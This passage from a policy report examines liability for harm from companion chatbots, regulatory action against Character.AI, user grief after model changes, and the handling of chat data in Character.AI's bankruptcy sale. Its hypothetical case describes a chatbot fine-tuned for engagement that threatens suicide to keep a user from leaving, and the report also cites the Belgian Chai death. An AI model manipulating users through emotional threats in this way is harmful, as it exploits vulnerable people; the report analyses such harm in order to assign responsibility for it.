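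Illinois and other states had been investigating Character.AI since Garcia sued. In October, a coalition of 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court about their concerns. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the investigation identified potential violations, which is weaker than a finding that the company broke the law.

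#### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots, approve characters and make money from engagement. The seven included Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, but not Chai or Replika's owner. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect wrongdoing. It appears not to have published a report yet. In October 2026 it also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, but over safety incidents at the two companies (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

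#### Chai in Belgium

In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after talking for about six weeks with a Chai character called Eliza. His widow believed he would still be alive without the conversations. He had already been very anxious about climate change, and no court appears to have examined what caused his death or whether Chai was responsible.

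Chai added a crisis message after the report. Its model at the time was based on GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI. Thomas Rianlan, a Chai co-founder, told *Vice* that it wouldn't be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai had made it more emotional and engaging. Few operators have accepted responsibility so plainly for the behaviour of a downloaded model.

### A two-person operator and a harmed adult

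Suppose two friends run a companion site through a limited company that earns $1,500 a month and has $4,000 in the bank. They downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it to keep people chatting. A stranger wrote the nine-word description of Captain Marek, one of the site's characters, which ends "Hates it when people leave."

Ruth, 34, talks to Marek, a companion chatbot, for four hours a night. He starts threatening to drown himself whenever she says good night. Over five months she stops seeing her friends and loses her job, and then she harms herself and needs hospital treatment. Two months before she harmed herself, another user had emailed both operators about Marek's threats, and neither replied.

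| Party | Knowledge | Control | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | The email, and access to every chat | Fine-tuning, filters, Marek's place in the catalogue | $4,000 |
| Model supplier | General risks of role-play | The original training, but nothing after the download | Possibly billions |
| Marek's creator | The description, but not the chats | Nine words | Probably little |
| Hosting company | Nothing specific | The processors it rents out | Substantial |

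Ruth's best claim is that the operators were negligent. The email made the harm foreseeable, and they could have removed Marek in a minute. They would reply that she was an adult who knew Marek was artificial, and a court might reduce her compensation for that reason. They might also blame the creator and invoke Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. But the operators' own system generated the threats, not the creator, and it is unsettled whether Section 230 covers such output.

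The supplier took no part in building the site, so Ruth would have to prove that the model was already defective when the operators downloaded it. An expert could run the original and fine-tuned models with Marek's description and say good night to each 200 times. If two of the original's replies contained suicide threats and 60 of the fine-tuned version's did, the operators' training would be the more likely cause. If the counts were 55 and 60, the case against the supplier would be stronger. The supplier could still argue that a model isn't defective because it can write a desperate character, since novelists need that ability too.

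The hosting company is an unlikely defendant, since it provided the same service to everyone. The creator is also an unlikely defendant, because the description contains no instruction to make threats.

Suppose a jury puts Ruth's losses at $800,000 and assigns 70% of the blame to the operators, 20% to the supplier and 10% to Ruth. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, Ruth collects $160,000 from the supplier and the operators' $4,000. In a state where she can collect everything from either defendant, the supplier may have to pay $716,000 for a failure that was mostly the operators'. Ruth can collect from the friends' personal savings only if they were personally negligent or misused the company. Much of the argument would therefore be about the supplier's 20%.

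The result could differ in the European Union. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, new rules treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm. The maker of a defective component can also be liable. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This would protect a hobbyist who released a model, but perhaps not a company that released one to promote its business.

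### Proposals for dividing responsibility

The simplest rule makes the operator alone responsible. The operator is usually the only party that sees the chats and can remove a character. The rule also tells users whom to sue. California and New York take roughly this approach in their companion chatbot laws. But under this rule Ruth would receive $4,000, and a supplier that released a carelessly made model would pay nothing.

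Making operators liable even when they took care wouldn't help injured users if the operator had no money to pay them. It could also deter useful products. Law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, argues that courts see the harm in front of them but not the wider benefits of AI systems. Companion chatbots may comfort many people who never appear in court, though the evidence of lasting benefit is weak.

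A second option is to divide duties according to what each party controls. The supplier would be responsible for the model as released and for publishing accurate safety tests. The operator would be responsible for fine-tuning, memory, filters and crisis care, and the creator only for a description meant to cause harm. This fits Ruth's case better than the first rule. However, each party would have a reason to blame the others, and Ruth would have to pay experts to sort out their claims. On a service that blends models, she might not know which supplier to sue. A court could reduce this problem by holding the operator responsible for the whole loss unless the operator could use its logs to show which other party caused it.

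Suppliers could also have a duty to vet customers before selling them access to a model. Most now ask new customers little. Asking who will use the product and how the operator handles crises would identify some unprepared operators with little effort. But the friends in Ruth's case downloaded their model, so no supplier would have vetted them. Strict vetting could encourage more operators to download models too. It would also let a few suppliers decide which relationships adults may have with a chatbot, and they might find it safest to refuse all romantic products.

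Compulsory insurance could cover damages that small operators can't pay. Suppose one small site in 1,000 leads to a $2 million award each year. The average cost is then $2,000 per site, before the insurer's expenses. Ruth's operators could afford that out of $18,000 a year, but Seewa AI, with about $1,200, could not. Supporters could reply that a site that can't cover the harm it may cause shouldn't serve lonely people. A bigger difficulty is that insurers have almost no claims data, so they might set very high premiums or exclude suicide, the loss that matters most. Anonymous sites would probably ignore the requirement.

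Incident reporting could protect future users, though it wouldn't compensate anyone. Operators would have to tell a regulator about deaths, serious self-harm and credible reports of characters encouraging either. The regulator could then warn the model's developer and other operators using the same model. In the Belgian case, the public learned of the death from a newspaper.

The main objection to reporting is that it may discourage operators from looking for harm. Each report is evidence that the company knew about a danger, so an operator worried about liability might stop reading complaints. Reports could also expose private conversations. A law could require operators to review complaints and penalise those that hide incidents. It could also keep the reports out of private lawsuits while leaving the chat logs available to claimants. Ruth could still use the other user's email to prove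 what her operators knew.

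## Changing, selling or closing a companion service

Users can also lose a companion even if nobody breaks the law. Captain Marek exists only while somebody pays to run a model that plays him, and over several years the operator will probably have to replace that model or stop paying.

An operator that buys access to a model has to switch models when the supplier retires it. Anthropic, for example, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice. An operator with an open-weight model can keep it, but may still switch to a cheaper one to save on computing, which made up 45% of Character.AI's costs, according to Rijo. New rules can also force a change. From January 2027, New York's law will require operators to give minors a version without much of what makes Marek seem like a friend. An operator can also run out of money.

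### How users have reacted

In February 2023, soon after Italy's order against Luka, Replika's companions began refusing erotic role-play. Luka had not warned users. Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources, and in late March the company restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before February.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, treated the update as a natural experiment. They compared Reddit posts from before and after it, then ran surveys and experiments. Many users felt that their companion had been replaced by a different one. The more strongly they felt this, the more they mourned and the less they valued the new version. Users also reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

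The study shows that a change to one feature can feel like losing someone. Because upset users are more likely to post, the study can't be used to estimate how many people felt that way. Replika reported about 250,000 paying users at the time and claimed that roughly 60% of them had a romantic relationship with their companion. That would be about 150,000 people, most of whom presumably never wrote about the change.

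When the companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023, Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users for *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024). Some were fairly indifferent, while others grieved as they would for a person. Some tried to rebuild their companion on another app.

General assistants can cause the same problem. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because many people protested. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from that protest. Some people missed a tool that suited their work and others missed a companion, but having no choice about the switch seems to have angered both groups. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though given ChatGPT's size that could be several hundred thousand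 people.

These cases fit the immediate rise in distress that Do and colleagues found across 30 changes to companion services.

### Separating new distress from old

Some people who write desperate posts after a change were already desperate before it. Many users started using the app during a bereavement or a break-up, so researchers who surveyed them only after the change would wrongly attribute all their distress to it.

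Suppose an operator replaces Marek's model for a random half of his users, and two weeks later for the rest. The operator asks both groups about distress before the first change and again a week after it.

| | Severely distressed before | Severely distressed a week after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 10% | 16% | 6 points |
| Old model | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

A survey of the first group after the change would find 16% severely distressed. The new model's estimated effect is only 4 of those 16 percentage points, because severe distress also rose by 2 points among people who still had the old model. That estimate may be too low, since users still waiting for the change could have read about it on Reddit and started to worry.

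The operator should ask users again how they are doing after one month and six months. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. Most of them used ChatGPT for work, so the result may not apply to someone who has lost a companion chatbot. A user could feel better after a month despite a painful first week, but that first week could still be unsafe.

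Distress that began before a companion was changed still matters to the operator, because a user who was already thinking about suicide may be the least able to cope if the companion turns cold overnight.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. By October 2026, it was losing $8–9 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed enormous legal costs, but conceded that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The company went bankrupt even though it had made its product cheaper to run.

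The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October, which let it keep operating under a court's supervision while it looked for a buyer. It told users that it would wind the platform down if no suitable bid arrived. In *An Update on Character.ai*, it also said that subscriptions and billing would continue for now, and that users could export their data or delete their accounts.

Disney made the first offer, $20 million to license some of the company's technology and other intellectual property, but not the app or users' chats. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Disney also said it would hire most of the staff. Whoever bought the app might therefore have to run it without many of the people who knew how its safeguards worked.

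#### The $10 million bid

On 14 November, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm set up the day before, as the first bidder for the app and user data, at $10 million in cash plus some liabilities. Character.AI asked the court to keep the firm's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. The judge approved the firm as lead bidder only after Character.AI identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

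By then, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia had objected to the sale. It covered more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The data included chats, IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The states pointed to a line in the company's privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). They argued that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour deletion requests.

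The contract gave them good reason to worry. An early draft left out all nine conditions that the states had set, as Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found. The signed version of 16 November added statements by Character.AI about consent, age checks and minors, but these expired when the sale closed. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the contract also required a court order that would:

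- let the chats move without anyone's further consent
- protect the buyer from liability for conversations before the sale
- impose no duties on the buyer that it had not accepted.

US bankruptcy law gives users some protection. If a company's privacy policy told customers that it would not transfer their personal data, a sale must either fit that policy or win the court's approval after a privacy ombudsman has had a chance to review it. To approve the sale, the court must also find that nobody has shown it would break other laws. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman at the states' urging. Lucy Thomson took the role on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction.

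The company also had a reasonable argument for transferring the chats with the app. Without them, the buyer would have given every user a Marek who remembered nothing. California's privacy law also generally doesn't treat the transfer of data with a business in bankruptcy as a "sale", provided the buyer uses it in line with that law. But the court could let the chats transfer and still require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy, which would give users continuity while limiting what the buyer could do with their data.

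#### The winning bid

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction on 1 December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If that deal fails, Immersive Holdings can buy the platform.

The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), confirms that chats will move with the platform, but that the accounts of under-18s and all associated data will not. In early December the sale still needed court approval. The judge had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to close the deal around the end of the month.

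Excluding minors' data is a real concession, but it probably won't cover every chat a minor wrote. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult will appear as one in the records. A 19-year-old's account may include chats from when she was 16, which the states had also asked to protect. The announcement also doesn't specify what will happen to the excluded data. The buyer has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards, but users will be much safer if the court's order makes that promise legally binding.

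Models keep what they have learned from users' chats even if the chats are left out of the sale. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should have paused the sale until it knew how the company had built its models. The states asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models, including one against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from children under 13.

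Destroying the models would also change the characters that adults use. Since Character.AI now fine-tunes open-weight models, the buyer could fine-tune the original models again without minors' chats. That would cost far less than building a new model, but Marek might still sound different.

He may change anyway, because the new owner will have to earn more from users, spend less on them, or both. The company's recent losses are so large that about three months of them equal the cash price.

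### A procedure for changing or closing a service

The steps below are for closing a service, and most also apply to a major change of model. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the costs are rough estimates.

| Step | Main cost | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Give 60 days' notice | Two more months of running the service | EU consumer law requires reasonable notice of changes that make a digital service materially worse; no general US rule |
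| Let users export chats | A few days to a few weeks of programming | Access rights in the EU and, for larger businesses, California |
| Change gradually | Running two models at once | No general rule |
| Support attached users | Staff time | No specific rule, but crisis duties last until the service closes |
| Delete data | Programming, plus secure storage for records that must stay | EU law limits how long companies keep data; California requires larger businesses to delete on request, with exceptions |
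| Limit transfers | A lower sale price | Partly, through privacy law and the US bankruptcy rule above |

China has come closest to regulating closure directly. Its draft rules of December 2025 would require providers of human-like services to take steps such as warning users before withdrawing a feature.

**Notice.** The company should announce the closing date in its own name and stop selling annual subscriptions on the day of the announcement. Two months' notice would have cost Character.AI another $16–18 million at its recent rate of loss. An insolvent company may not have the money, so operators should set aside a closing fund while they can still afford one. A daily message cap would reduce the cost of the notice period without changing how Marek talks.

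**Export.** Users should get their chats, the stored memories and any characters they wrote, in a format that other software can read. Someone who sends 150 messages a day accumulates about 110,000 messages in a year, including the replies. At 50 words each, that is roughly 33 megabytes of text, which costs less than a cent to send. Marek's description is harder to export because it belongs to the stranger who wrote it. The operator could ask creators for permission when it announces the closure.

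Export also has risks. A user can load the file into a service with no safeguards, and anyone who finds the file can read her most private conversations. The download page should warn her about both risks.

If only the model is changing, users should be able to try the new Marek beside the old one and choose when to switch before the deadline. Character.AI did something similar in September by leaving existing chats on their old style. An operator running an open-weight model can keep the old version for as long as it can pay to run it, but one using a paid service has to move users before the supplier retires the old model.

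**Support.** The operator can't reliably tell from chat logs who is most attached, so it should offer help to everyone and contact the heaviest users directly. If 2% of a service's 10,000 users each want half an hour with a trained person, that takes 100 hours, or about $4,000 at $40 an hour. For the same share of its nearly 400 users, Seewa AI would need about four hours.

Before the service closes, Marek can have a last conversation with any user who wants one. He shouldn't beg the user to save him, describe the closure as his death, or recommend a competitor that pays for referrals.

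**Deletion.** After the export period, the operator should delete chats from its live systems, backups and training data, then tell users when it has finished. It can't always delete everything, because the chat logs may be the best evidence for someone like Ruth, and a company facing a lawsuit usually has to preserve relevant records. It should keep ordinary staff from accessing those records and delete them when the case ends.

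If the operator sells the service, users should have at least 30 days to delete their data before it moves. The sale contract should bind the buyer to the existing privacy policy, require it to honour later deletion requests and bar it from reselling the chats separately. Buyers will probably pay less on those terms, so an operator should write them into its privacy policy while it is still solvent, before its creditors have a reason to want the highest price.
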